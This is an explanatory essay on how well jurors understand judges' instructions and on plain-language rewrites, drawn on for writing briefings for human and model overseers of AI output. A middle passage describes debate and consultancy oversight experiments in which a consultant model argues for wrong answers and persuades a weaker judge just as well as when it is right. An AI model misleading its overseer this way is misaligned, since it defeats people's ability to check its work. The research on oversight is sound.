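# Designing instructions for human and model overseers: what research on jury instructions shows

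## What is a jury instruction, and who oversees AI systems in a similar way?

A jury is a group of ordinary citizens who decide the disputed facts of a court case. Most of them know little law, so the judge has to explain which rules apply, how much proof those rules require and how to treat doubtful evidence. A jury instruction is what the judge tells jurors about the law and how to reach a verdict. British and Australian lawyers call it a direction. Since the 1970s, psychologists, linguists and lawyers have run experiments to test whether jurors understand and follow their instructions.

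Developers of AI systems similarly ask people, and increasingly other AI models, to judge whether a system's output is correct, safe or acceptable. A person or model that does this is an overseer. The briefing is everything the overseer learns beforehand about the task, the criteria, the evidence and the required proof. Research on juries is relevant to how to write a briefing.

### What a jury decides, and when the judge instructs it

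In American federal courts, the judge determines the law and the jury determines the facts, as the United States District Court's *Handbook for Trial Jurors* explains. In a criminal trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty of each charge. The judge decides the sentence, which jurors must not consider. In a civil trial, the plaintiff makes a claim against the defendant, such as a claim for payment under a contract, and the jury decides the facts on which the claim depends.

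The handbook divides a civil trial into eight stages. The lawyers make opening statements, the plaintiff presents evidence, the defendant answers it, the plaintiff may rebut the answer, and the lawyers make closing arguments. The judge then instructs the jury, which retires to deliberate and returns a verdict. So jurors may hear all the evidence before they hear the law they are supposed to apply to it. They also must not treat the lawyers' statements as evidence, and must disregard a lawyer's account of the law where it differs from the judge's.

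In *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012) studied recordings of fifty civil juries in Arizona. Judges gave general instructions at the start, answered jurors' questions along the way and handed each juror a written set at the end. The final set averaged seventeen pages. The first seven were the same in every trial and contained general rules, such as a ban on guessing about facts. The rest covered the specific case, such as what the plaintiff had to prove or which kinds of damages the jury could consider.

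Pre-instruction means explaining the relevant law to jurors before they hear the evidence, and courts differ in how much of it they do. According to the Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, Scottish judges give brief opening directions on general matters such as the presumption of innocence, but explain the legal issues in the particular case only after all the evidence. The review also describes the route to verdict, a written series of mostly factual questions whose answers lead the jury to a verdict. Scottish judges use it only occasionally.

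Courts also differ in how closely the judge ties the law to the facts. Gibbons (2017) acknowledges that he is simplifying when he writes in *Towards Clearer Jury Instructions* that American judges keep to law and procedure, while judges in most other common-law countries must connect their directions to the facts and issues of the case. American federal judges are a partial exception because they may summarise the evidence.

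### Burden and standard of proof

Some instructions tell jurors what to do when the evidence leaves them in doubt. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win.

New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998) is a complete civil instruction that covers both in four sentences. The first defines a "preponderance of the evidence" as the amount of evidence that leads jurors to conclude "that the allegation is probably true". Under the second, a party must convince them that its allegation is "more likely true than not true". Under the third, if the evidence on an issue is "equally balanced", the party has not proved it. Under the fourth, the party with the burden therefore "has failed with respect to that particular issue".

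Suppose Jones sues Smith for hitting him. Jones has proved the point if the jurors think it slightly more likely than not that Smith hit him, and he loses if they cannot tell. *Pattern Jury Instructions* (Boardman, 1964) quotes the lawyer David Mellinkoff, who made up this example and thought a judge should simply tell the jury, referring to Jones, that "it is his job to satisfy you that Smith hit him". If Smith says he acted in self-defence, Smith has to prove that. The burden of proof is therefore assigned issue by issue, and both sides can have one in the same trial.

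Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution and set the standard much higher. American judges require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. English judges mostly use the word "sure", following the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), which gives them draft directions. McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026) report in *Are you sure?* that the Compendium's example was unchanged in December 2025. Under that example, the prosecution succeeds only if jurors "have been made sure of D's guilt" (D is the defendant), and jurors who are not sure must acquit.

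The English wording goes back to a 1950 judgment, and judges came to prefer it because juries had trouble with "reasonable doubt". McKeown (2022), in *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof*, argues that the change replaced one difficulty with another. Jurors used to ask what makes a doubt reasonable. Now they ask how sure they have to be, and sometimes whether they must be 100 per cent sure, which the example direction does not specify. Experiments can test whether any wording fixes a threshold in jurors' minds.

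### Why courts use standard texts

Judges did not always instruct juries. *The Rocky Road to Legal Reform* (Tiersma, 2001) recounts an English case of 1314 in which jurors who had to decide the legal status of a piece of land protested that they were not "men of law". The judge told them to say what they felt. Early American juries often decided questions of law as well as fact. Judges regained the power to decide questions of law over the nineteenth century, and in 1895 the Supreme Court held that jurors had no right to decide them even in criminal cases. The judge's instructions then mattered a great deal. Appeal courts examined the wording and could reverse the verdict and order a new trial if the judge had misstated the law.

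Judges and lawyers used to draft new instructions for each trial. In 1935 William Palmer, a judge in Los Angeles, complained in an article about the time this wasted and proposed a shared collection. California judges and lawyers published the first one in 1938, and other states followed. A pattern instruction is a text of this sort that a committee drafts for judges to use in every case of the same kind.

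Pattern instructions were originally meant to save time, but Boardman, in a survey of the movement written for North Dakota lawyers, ranked legal accuracy as the most important reason to adopt them. Supporters measured accuracy by how rarely appeal courts overturned verdicts. Over one two-year period, California, which had pattern instructions, saw 17 reversals in 250 negligence decisions, while in Missouri faulty instructions alone led to 51 reversals in 250. The two states differ in many other ways, so these figures cannot show how much the pattern instructions contributed.

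The surest way for an instruction to survive an appeal was to copy words that a court or legislature had already approved, because an appeal court could not easily fault a judge for reading out a statute. Tiersma, who sat on a committee that redrafted California's instructions, notes that one definition of reasonable doubt still in use in 2001 came word for word from an 1850 Massachusetts judgment. But lawyers had written statutes and judgments for other lawyers. The old California instruction on the civil burden of proof, which Boardman reprints, runs to about 140 words, 47 of them in a single sentence. New Jersey later stated roughly the same rule in fewer than 90 words.

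Gibbons, who advised the judges responsible for jury directions in the Australian state of Victoria, calls this the "two audience dilemma". Directions address both jurors and appeal judges, and in his view the appeal judges have become the dominant audience. Drafters did consider jurors. Boardman includes intelligibility among the aims of the movement, and the Illinois committee wanted its texts to sound conversational. But when clarity conflicted with approved wording, the approved wording usually took priority.

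Little in the legal system encouraged clearer instructions. Tiersma describes judges who answer a jury's question about an instruction by rereading it aloud, because explaining it in new words risks a reversal. Appeal courts presume that jurors understood their instructions, and they generally refuse to hear evidence from jurors that they did not. Frank Swain, a Los Angeles judge, did his own check by reading sixteen instructions to a first-year law school class, and none of the students passed the questionnaire he then gave them.

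### Who judges AI output

The most familiar overseers are human raters, who read a system's outputs and score them against a written criterion. For SummEval, a test collection of news summaries, raters scored fluency from one to five while looking at five summaries side by side. Their instructions were to consider whether the individual sentences were well written and grammatically correct. Developers also train models by rewarding outputs that people prefer, so a rater's mistakes can carry over into the system.

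A language model can do the rater's job. This model judge, often called an LLM judge, receives a written prompt with the criterion, the output to assess and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and in some set-ups an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compared the prompts that three research groups wrote for model judges on the SummEval fluency task. One group kept the raters' definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another wrote its own definition and cut the scale to three points, and the third gave no definition. All three were supposedly measuring the same thing but used different instructions, much as American trial judges before 1938 each had their own version of the law.

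Rating gets harder when the overseer knows less than the system. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI, and two of them resemble a trial. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. The judge may be a person or a model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models as stand-ins for human judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

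One of their tasks uses a long article, a question about it and two possible answers, one of them correct. The debaters can read the article, but the judge cannot. The experimenters assign each debater a different answer, so one has to defend the wrong one. Each debater reasons in private, then writes an argument supported by passages from the article. A software tool checks that each passage occurs in the article, which protects the judge from invented quotations but not from misleading ones. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer, which the experimenters compare with the correct one. In the consultancy version, the judge questions a single model for a fixed number of rounds, and in half of the runs that model argues for the wrong answer.

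Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task Kenton and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, judges were also more accurate with debate than with no assistance, but not more accurate than judges who could read the article. When the consultant could choose which answer to argue for, the judge found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right one or the wrong one. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so this last result matters more than the exact accuracies.

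A judge who must choose between two answers has to guess when the arguments are equally strong, unless there is a way to handle a tie. Civil courts use the burden of proof to decide such ties. An oversight task can instead allow a verdict that takes neither side, such as "conflicting" or "not enough evidence".

The juror in Jones's case and the judge in a debate are both non-experts who have to apply someone else's rule to contested evidence, much of which comes from parties arguing for a side. But jurors deliberate together over one case in a public court, while an overseer may work alone through thousands of items and may be a model rather than a person.

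### Where an instruction can fail

An instruction affects a verdict only if the juror notices, remembers, understands, accepts and applies it. The Scottish review treats attention, memory and comprehension as separate difficulties, and Diamond and colleagues distinguish jurors who misunderstand the law from jurors who resist it. Wogalter and colleagues describe a similar sequence of stages for safety warnings. *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* summarises their model, in which a failure at any stage can stop a warning from changing what people do.

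Length alone can make jurors lose attention. In a 1950 California case, the judge gave sixty-nine instructions, which filled more than thirty-three pages of the record. A juror who stops paying attention while listening cannot go back and reread what they missed. Instructions can also be hard to remember. Trials in Scotland's High Court, which hears the most serious cases, lasted five days on average, and jurors there do not normally receive their directions in writing.

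Jurors can misunderstand an instruction even when its words are ordinary. Illinois once told jurors in capital cases to choose a sentence other than death if they did "not unanimously find" that there were "no mitigating factors sufficient to preclude" a death sentence. Diamond and colleagues count four negatives in the full sentence. A written copy would help a juror who had forgotten the instruction, but not one who misunderstood "preclude", as many college students did when the linguist Judith Levi tested them informally. Jurors tend to do poorly on comprehension tests, which measure whether people can recognise or restate an instruction.

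Some jurors understand a rule and reject it. Diamond and colleagues found modest pockets of resistance in Arizona and suggest that the jurors' common sense was sometimes better than the legal rule. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments by Hu and colleagues in which models often relied on their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. It is harder to say what went wrong with a model judge, because a score alone does not show whether the model misread the definition or overrode it.

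Finally, a juror may restate a rule perfectly and still get the case wrong. An application test checks for this by giving people a set of facts and seeing whether they use the instruction to reach the right result. Many experiments are mock jury studies, in which volunteers follow a simulated trial and give verdicts, with or without deliberation. These studies can also show when an instruction changes verdicts in the wrong way. For example, a court may warn jurors about mistaken eyewitnesses in the hope of a sensitivity effect, in which jurors become better at separating strong evidence from weak. If jurors instead believe good and bad witnesses equally less, the warning has had a scepticism effect.

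## How well do jurors understand the instructions that courts give them?

People who have just heard a standard jury instruction usually answer between 45 and 75 per cent of the questions about it correctly. The results look better in recordings of real juries in Arizona, where about four in five of the jurors' remarks about the law were accurate. These figures come from different ways of measuring understanding, and every measure misses some of what jurors understand or misunderstand.

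### How researchers measure understanding

In a paraphrase test, people hear an instruction and restate it in their own words, and researchers count how many of the essential points they get right. Charrow and Charrow used this method on California's civil instructions in 1979 to find out which phrases people had trouble understanding. The test also measures memory and the ability to explain things, so people may restate a rule badly even though they understand it, or repeat a phrase without understanding it.

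True/false tests are easier to score, but people can guess. Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, gave mock jurors 18 true/false questions about the judge's instructions in a murder trial. They averaged 11.7 correct answers. Guessers would average nine, and a group of some two hundred would almost never average 11.7 by luck, so Ellsworth's description of the result as not significantly different from guessing fits one juror's score better than the group's average. If the jurors guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about five of the 18 answers.

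Multiple-choice questions make a lucky guess less likely. Severance and Loftus (1982), in *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions*, offered four statements about criminal intent, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. One statement was that nobody can prove intent without a psychologist's testimony. The correct one was that intent can be proved "when a person acts with a clear purpose". But many people could rule out the statement about the psychologist without having heard a judge's instruction, so a right answer may not be a result of the instruction.

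Application tests come closest to a juror's real job. In one of Severance and Loftus's examples, a used-car dealer claims that the accused hot-wired a car and drove it to the ocean. Participants rate, from −3 to +3, how much they agree that the accused has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was somewhere else. They should disagree, because the prosecution has the burden of proof. Someone who picked a side at random would be right half the time. A wrong answer is hard to interpret, since the person may have misunderstood the rule, misread the facts or disliked the rule.

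The cheapest method is to ask jurors whether they understood. It mainly measures their confidence.

### Scores on standard instructions

Researchers have tested instructions on people with very different amounts of context. Strawn and Buchanan (1976) showed Florida jurors a 25-minute video of criminal instructions without a trial. Elwork, Sales and Alfini (1982) tested large samples of jurors in the Midwest. Saxton (1998) surveyed people in Wyoming who had served on real civil juries, and Lynch and Haney (2000) tested mock jurors in a capital case, where the jury may choose a death sentence. Severance and Loftus showed 216 students, all registered voters, an hour-long video of a burglary trial. A third of them then heard Washington State's pattern instructions, including specific instructions on intent, reasonable doubt and previous convictions.

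| Study | People tested | Measure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawn and Buchanan | Florida jurors | Multiple choice and true/false | 73% |
| Charrow and Charrow | People who heard California civil instructions | Paraphrase | 54% |
| Elwork and colleagues | Midwestern jurors | Comprehension test | 51% in a complex case, 65% in a simpler one |
| Severance and Loftus | Students who heard the full instructions | Multiple choice | 70% |
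| Ellsworth | Californian adults on mock juries | True/false | 65% |
| Saxton | Former civil jurors in Wyoming | Questionnaire after the trial | 58% |
| Lynch and Haney | Mock jurors in a capital case | Comprehension test | 47% |

The figures for Charrow, Elwork, Saxton and Lynch come from Diamond and colleagues' review of earlier research. The review also cites work by Wiener and colleagues in which mock jurors' accuracy on key concepts in capital cases rarely exceeded 70 per cent. In *Jury Instructions* (1988), Steele and Thornburg report that jurors understood less than half of the pattern instructions tested.

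Diamond and colleagues' review mistakenly gives a much lower accuracy, about 30 to 36 per cent, for Severance and Loftus's participants. Those are the percentages of wrong answers in the original table: 35.6 per cent for students who heard no instructions, 34.7 for those who heard only a general introduction and 29.6 for those who heard the full set. The students therefore answered about 64 to 70 per cent of the questions correctly.

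More worryingly, students given the full instructions scored only six percentage points higher than students given none. Jurors may use previous convictions to judge whether the defendant is telling the truth, but not whether he is guilty. Students got 52 per cent of the answers about this rule wrong, with or without the instruction. On the application test, students scored 60 per cent with the full instructions and 58 per cent without them, which was not a significant difference overall.

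Other comparisons with uninstructed people are just as discouraging. Strawn and Buchanan's video improved understanding overall, but not on four of the nine topics, including reasonable doubt. In one 1977 experiment that included a full trial, Elwork, Sales and Alfini found no reliable difference between people who heard Michigan's negligence instructions and people who heard none. In 1992, Reifman and colleagues found that real jurors whose judge had instructed them on an issue rarely knew more about it than jurors whose judge had not.

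A score of 70 per cent can mean that the instruction taught people very little, if they could have answered most of the questions using common sense. Anyone testing a briefing for overseers should therefore also test people who have not read it.

The wording of the test questions also matters. Severance and Loftus ran a second experiment with the same trial and another 216 students, after clarifying some confusing questions. Students who heard no instructions got 29.3 per cent wrong, down from 35.6 per cent in the first experiment. They suggest that the clearer questions may explain the drop, although a different group of students could also have done better by chance. The drop was about as large as the benefit of hearing the full instructions in the first experiment.

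### Do jurors know when they have misunderstood?

Most jurors think they understood the instructions. Diamond and colleagues cite a 2007 study of criminal juries by Devine and colleagues in which 84 per cent of jurors said the law was clear and understandable after the instructions. In a 1977 Pennsylvania study, O'Mara and von Eckartsberg compared jurors' opinions of their own understanding with researchers' ratings and found that the jurors overestimated how well they understood. Some jurors also doubt that the rest of the jury followed the law as well as they did.

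Overconfident jurors are unlikely to ask for help. Severance and Loftus collected a year of written questions from deliberating juries in King County, Washington. Only 99 of 405 juries sent the judge a question, and some of those questions were unrelated to the law, such as requests to call home. Jurors in Washington had a written copy of the instructions, so those who asked about the law had probably misunderstood it rather than forgotten it. Several criminal juries asked what "intent" meant. One reported that it was split eleven to one because a juror needed a better definition, and the judge told the jurors to read the instructions again.

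Ratings of difficulty are of some use. In the Arizona recordings, juries that found their instructions harder made more legal errors. But they also talked more about the law, and the ratings did not predict the percentage of their remarks that were wrong. Asking overseers whether a briefing was clear may show which parts they will argue about, but it cannot replace testing them on it.

### What fifty Arizona juries said about the law

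The Arizona Jury Project was set up to study what would happen if jurors could discuss a case during breaks in the trial, rather than how well they understood instructions. The Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film both these discussions and the final deliberations. More than 95 per cent of jurors agreed to take part. Every lawyer and litigant in a case also had to agree, which left the researchers with 22 per cent of the eligible trials. About half of the fifty cases involved motor vehicles, and the median award was $25,500.

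Diamond and colleagues transcribed 78,864 comments by jurors and identified those that drew on the judge's instructions. They excluded remarks such as "I don't think it was his fault", which a juror could have made without hearing any law, but counted a remark that fault required negligence. They found 13,519 comments about the law, or 17 per cent of the total. On 46 of the 50 juries, someone read an instruction aloud.

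Seventy-nine per cent of the jurors' comments about the law were accurate. Another 16 per cent showed a misunderstanding, 3 per cent showed resistance to a rule the juror knew, and the researchers could not classify the rest. The share of legal comments that were wrong ranged from zero to 68 per cent across juries, with a median of 18 per cent.

Another juror, the judge or both corrected 47 per cent of jurors' misunderstandings of the law, and most of the corrections came from fellow jurors. Uncorrected misunderstandings made up about 9 per cent of all comments on the law.

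Jurors corrected three-quarters of the misreadings of ordinary words, but an overseer working alone has no one else to correct a misreading. In one product case, the plaintiff could win only if the product was both defective and unreasonably dangerous. One juror asked whether to award money for a product that was just defective. Another pointed to the written instruction and said, "I think the 'and' is important there."

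The researchers sorted misunderstandings into language, structural and omission errors, and counted resistance separately:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Comments | Corrected | Awards affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | A juror misreads a word or phrase | 601 | 49% | 1 |
| Structural | A juror connects unrelated instructions or misses a real connection | 334 | 45% | 4 |
| Omission | A juror fills a gap that the instructions leave open | 1,234 | 46% | 2 |
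| Resistance | A juror knows the rule and departs from it | 438 | Not applicable | 0 |

The most damaging language error involved the phrase "services rendered", which referred to medical services in the list of possible damages. One jury thought it included the work of the plaintiff's lawyer and asked the judge, who directed the jurors to the page they were already reading. They took this as confirmation and increased the award by a third to cover legal fees.

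The structural errors that changed awards all arose when the plaintiff was partly to blame. Jurors in these cases are supposed to decide the plaintiff's total losses and, separately, each side's share of the blame. The court then reduces the award by the plaintiff's share. If the losses are $10,000 and the plaintiff bears 20 per cent of the blame, the plaintiff should receive $8,000. Four of the nine juries that made awards in such cases raised the total so that the plaintiff would still receive what they thought was fair. One correctly worked out that it had to multiply by 1.25 to offset the reduction. Another multiplied by 1.2, which would turn $10,000 into $12,000 and leave the plaintiff with $9,600. Diamond and colleagues treat these as misunderstandings, but acknowledge that the jurors may have preferred a different rule.

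In one example of an omission error, the instructions listed the losses for which jurors could compensate the plaintiff but did not mention tax. One jury reduced an award for lost wages because the plaintiff would have paid tax on them. Nobody told jurors that insurance was legally irrelevant unless they asked, and they discussed it in 31 of the 50 cases, apparently unaware that it was irrelevant.

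One juror resisted politely, beginning "Now I know we're not supposed to consider this" and then pointing out how much the plaintiff's lawyer would take. Only 31 comments were openly defiant in this way. The researchers inferred resistance in the other cases because jurors persisted after the judge or several other jurors had corrected them, but some of these jurors may not have taken in the correction.

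### Why did Ellsworth's juries do worse?

Ellsworth's mock juries did much worse at discussing the law. She recruited 216 adults in California, most of them through newspaper advertisements, and showed them a two-and-a-half-hour video of a murder trial, including half an hour of instructions. They then deliberated for an hour in eighteen juries of twelve, and no jury reached a verdict in that time.

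Of the jurors' statements about the law, 51 per cent were correct, 21 per cent were clearly wrong and 28 per cent were unclear. Ellsworth found that no jury's final definitions of the four possible verdicts were all correct.

The difference from Arizona comes partly from how the researchers classified statements. Ellsworth classified more than a quarter of hers as "unclear", while the Arizona team did so with fewer than 2 per cent. Without the unclear statements, 71 per cent were correct in Ellsworth's study and about 80 per cent in Arizona, which narrows the gap from 28 percentage points to about ten.

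Ellsworth's juries corrected only 12 per cent of their wrong or unclear statements. The way the statements were classified does not explain this low rate, because even if every correction had dealt with a clear error, the juries would have fixed fewer than a third of the clear errors. When a jury changed its position on a point of law, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one nearly as often as the reverse. Ellsworth found that the most forceful speaker usually prevailed. On two juries, people who had voted "not guilty" switched to manslaughter because others persuaded them that self-defence was the same as involuntary manslaughter, which the judge had said did not apply.

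Real juries can go wrong in the same way. Steele and Thornburg describe a Texas case in which jurors had to decide whether a driver could have avoided a collision by taking ordinary care. One juror insisted that answering yes would make the young man "the same as a murderer", and another changed his vote as a result. The Texas Supreme Court agreed that they had misread the question but refused to order a new trial.

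Ellsworth's juries were much better with facts than with the law. They corrected factual errors while deliberating, and afterwards they outscored people who had watched the trial but not deliberated on questions about the facts. The two groups did equally well on the true/false test of the law. Jurors can pool what they remember of the evidence, but it is harder for them to pool knowledge of a rule that none of them absorbed.

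Diamond and colleagues suggest that written copies may explain some of the difference, since every Arizona juror had one and Ellsworth's jurors had none. The way Arizona jurors corrected each other fits this explanation, but Severance and Loftus's deliberating students also had a written copy, and up to half an hour of discussion barely improved their test scores. Arizona's jurors also had more time, a real verdict to reach and a judge who could answer questions. No experiment separated these differences, so it is impossible to tell how much each one mattered.

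### Is legal jargon the main problem?

Diamond and colleagues conclude that jargon is not the main cause of jurors' misunderstandings. Their counts support this if jargon means technical legal terms. Such terms caused 333 of the 2,169 misunderstandings, or 15 per cent, and 176 of those came from a single jury that struggled with the phrase "services rendered". Excluding those 176, the share falls to 8 per cent.

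The wording of instructions in general is harder to rule out as a cause of misunderstanding, though more than half of the misunderstandings were omission errors. Nearly nine in ten of those concerned insurance, legal fees or other costs. Jurors who talked about insurance had no instruction on it to misread. A comprehension test would normally miss these errors, since researchers write the questions about what an instruction contains. If omission errors are left out, language accounts for 64 per cent of the remaining misunderstandings and technical terms for 36 per cent, so jurors stumbled more often over ordinary words and the connections between instructions than over technical terms.

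The numbers also count comments rather than confused jurors, so a jury that keeps returning to the same phrase raises the total each time. Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect mistakes that jurors kept to themselves.

Many of the trials were also fairly simple. According to ABA Journal's *Jurors take instructions seriously, but do they understand them?* (2017), the trial consultant Susan Fillichio told a conference that she saw more misapplication of the law in mock trials and juror interviews. She suggested that the Arizona cases were relatively straightforward and that jurors struggle more in complicated business and patent disputes. Diamond and colleagues cite the corruption trial of Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, where jurors received more than a hundred pages of instructions and said they spent several days trying to understand them. Criminal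 juries must also apply definitions such as "intent", which the King County juries found hard even with the text in front of them.

Jurors' prior beliefs can mislead them even when a term sounds familiar. Ellsworth's jurors mentioned premeditation and deliberation, the best-known requirements for first-degree murder, 180 times, but they mentioned the definition of those words only 13 times. In Arizona, 81 per cent of jurors' references to the burden or standard of proof were correct. The errors typically came from someone applying "reasonable doubt" to a civil case, even though the instructions never used that phrase. Steele and Thornburg found the same mistake in a 1963 Texas judgment, where a juror had repeatedly told the others that the civil standard meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

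Experiments on rewritten instructions show that replacing difficult words raises comprehension scores. But simpler wording would not have helped the Arizona jurors decide what to do about insurance. Anyone writing a briefing also needs to find out what readers already believe and what they will expect it to cover.

### If jurors understand so little, why do judges agree with them?

Researchers have repeatedly asked trial judges what verdict they would have reached without a jury. In the largest study, which Kalven and Zeisel published in 1966, judges agreed with the jury in 78 per cent of 3,576 criminal trials and 78 per cent of about 4,000 civil trials. Kalven and Zeisel counted a hung jury as half an agreement. Diamond and colleagues list later studies with agreement between 63 and 77 per cent, including 77 per cent in 46 of the Arizona trials.

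This is some reassurance, but judges and juries can agree often for reasons unrelated to the instructions. If a judge and a jury each convicted at random and independently in 80 per cent of cases, they would still agree 68 per cent of the time. In real trials, strong evidence often leads both to the same verdict, whether or not the jurors can define the standard of proof. Diamond and colleagues add that jurors may share the values behind the law without understanding the instructions. They also mention that the law professor Michael Saks has suggested judges may influence jurors through nonverbal cues.

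Judge and jury can also agree about who should win when the jury has made a mistake about how much money to award. Misunderstandings affected the amount in seven of the Arizona cases, and a judge could have agreed with the jury about liability in all seven. But misunderstood instructions can account for at most the verdicts on which judge and jury disagree, which are about a quarter of verdicts, or a third in some civil samples. Some of those disagreements will be about which witness to believe.

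## Does rewriting instructions in plain language help?

Rewriting an instruction in plain language usually helps people understand it. Comprehension scores rose by 29 percentage points in one experiment and by three to twelve in several others, but one pair of experiments found no gain. It is much less clear whether plain language changes jurors' verdicts.

### What makes an instruction hard to follow?

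Jurors listening to a judge have to understand each sentence before the next one starts. *How Just Is Justice* (Randall, 2019) explains how several features of legal English make this harder. Janet Randall, a linguist, worked with a Massachusetts task force that wanted to rewrite the state's jury instructions.

| Feature | Example | Extra work for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked negatives | "not uncommon" | Work out the inner negative, then reverse it |
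| Passive verb | "All the evidence must be considered" | Take in the object first, then work out who has to act |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb) | "failure of recollection" | Fill in who fails to recollect what |
| Embedded clause | "The jurors after considering all of the evidence must agree on a decision" | Hold the unfinished main clause in memory during the interruption |
| Rare word | "notwithstanding" | Recall or guess the meaning while the judge keeps talking |
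| Presupposed term | "burden of proof", with no definition | Supply legal knowledge that nobody has provided |

Familiar words can also mislead. A juror may understand meeting a neighbour but not "meeting" a burden of proof. Randall cites research on former jurors in which more than half could not define "speculate", and more than half thought "preponderance of the evidence" meant either pondering the evidence slowly or looking at exhibits in the jury room.

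*Tackling Legalese* (2014) summarises an experiment in which people did significantly worse on Massachusetts jury instructions that contained passive verbs and presupposed information. But sentences with one of these features often have several other difficult features, so it is hard to tell which one lowered performance. In contracts, embedded clauses seem to impair understanding more than jargon does.

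### How California rewrote ten words

California's old civil jury instructions included the lines "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." Both sentences are short, with no legal terms or embedded clauses. But four of their ten words are negative in form or meaning ("failure", "misrecollection", "not" and "uncommon"), and three are nouns made from verbs. Neither sentence mentions a person, so jurors had to work out that the lines were about witnesses who forget things.

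The 2003 replacement is "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." "Failure of recollection" became "forget", with "people" as its subject and "things" as its object. "Misrecollection" became "make mistakes in what they remember", and "often" replaced both "common" and "not uncommon". The new version is one word longer.

The rewrite lost two shades of meaning. The old text implied that forgetting was somewhat more frequent than misremembering, which no juror needs to know. It also specified "innocent" errors, as opposed to lies. The new text just says "mistakes", which most people would take to mean honest ones.

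### What happened when researchers tested rewritten instructions?

Charrow and Charrow rewrote 14 of California's civil instructions in the 1970s. They made passive verbs active, turned nominalisations back into verbs and removed multiple negatives. They also used "must", "should" and "may" to show jurors what they had to do, and numbered the main points of an introductory instruction. Severance and Loftus quote one of the confusing passages that Charrow and Charrow rewrote, in which the judge told jurors never to "speculate to be true any insinuation suggested by a question asked a witness".

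The Charrows tested the rewritten instructions on 48 people who had come to court for jury service but had not sat on a trial. Half heard the original instructions and half heard the new ones. According to the Scottish Government review, comprehension improved by 35 to 41 per cent, depending on the measure. But participants heard each instruction on its own, without a trial, and never had to use it to decide anything.

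Elwork, Sales and Alfini showed 154 people a three-hour video of a trial over a car accident, followed by either Michigan's negligence instructions or a rewrite. The rewrite replaced "violated" with "broke", "statutes" with "law" and "occurrence" with "accident". It also explained ideas in an order that let each one build on the last. People who heard the rewrite did significantly better on a twelve-question comprehension test, but Severance and Loftus point out that this group was no better at applying the law to the case.

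The largest gain in percentage points came from the same team's next experiment, on criminal instructions. In that experiment, which *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982) describes, 314 people each saw one of two trials, either a burglary or a more complex case in which the defendant faced a charge of attempted murder and several alternatives and pleaded insanity. An examiner then questioned each person separately, using short-answer questions, which are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones. In the complex case, people who heard the original instructions answered 51 per cent correctly. A first rewrite raised this to 66 per cent, and revising that rewrite raised it to 80 per cent. A drafter who stopped after the first rewrite would have missed almost half of the gain.

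Severance and Loftus rewrote the Washington State instructions from their first experiment, basing some of the changes on mistakes that participants had made. For example, 29 per cent of participants had doubted that anyone could ever prove a mental state beyond a reasonable doubt. The old instruction on intent did not address this, so the new one added that such proof was possible. Unlike replacing a hard word, this change corrected a belief that people already had.

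Severance and Loftus tested the rewrite in their second experiment with students. The error rate on the multiple-choice questions was 24.3 per cent with the original instructions and 20.3 per cent with the new ones, which was not a significant difference. On the application test, the students who heard the new version did significantly better. Elwork's team had found the opposite pattern in the car accident case, where comprehension improved and application did not, so a gain on one kind of test does not guarantee a gain on the other. Severance and Loftus may have found a gain only in application because their application test recorded how strongly people agreed with a conclusion, and could therefore register a small shift in opinion that would not change the answer to a multiple-choice question.

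Severance, Greene and Loftus (1984), in *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, then tested rewritten instructions on current and former jurors, 306 of them by the Scottish review's count. Scores rose on both tests, but only the improvement on the instruction about previous convictions was statistically significant. The old version said such evidence "may be considered by you in deciding what weight or credibility" to give the defendant's testimony, "and for no other purpose". The new one told jurors directly that they may not use it to decide whether the defendant is guilty. The review suggests that the other gains were small because some of the rewritten instructions were still fairly complex.

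Randall's team compared the current versions of six Massachusetts civil instructions with plain-language ones. *Improving Jury Instructions* (Randall, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes the first experiment, in which 58 students listened to recordings and answered true/false questions. They got 77 per cent right with the current versions and 84 per cent with the plain ones. A larger experiment with 214 students found a smaller gain, from 83 to 86 per cent, among those who only listened. Students who could also read the text as they listened scored 87 per cent with the current versions and 90 per cent with the plain ones. The benefit of rewriting came from only two of the six instructions, the two with the most passive verbs and legal jargon.

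University students are good at listening to lectures, and many jurors have never been to university. Randall therefore repeated the test with 389 people from Massachusetts, whom she recruited online:

| Instructions | Listening only | Listening and reading |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 67% | 80% |
| Plain English | 79% | 85% |

After correcting for guessing, people who only listened to the instructions knew roughly a third of the answers with the current text and nearly three-fifths with the plain-language version. Giving people the current text to read helped about as much as rewriting it. Doing both helped most, although rewriting added only five points for people who were already reading along.

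The people who were given the current instructions may have differed from those given the plain-English ones, because the team had already reported online results for the current instructions in 2017 and may have recruited the plain-English groups later. Randall also found that scores on the current instructions fell as the share of passives and jargon rose, with a correlation of −0.7 among the students, but with only six instructions, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

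### Why did one rewrite fail?

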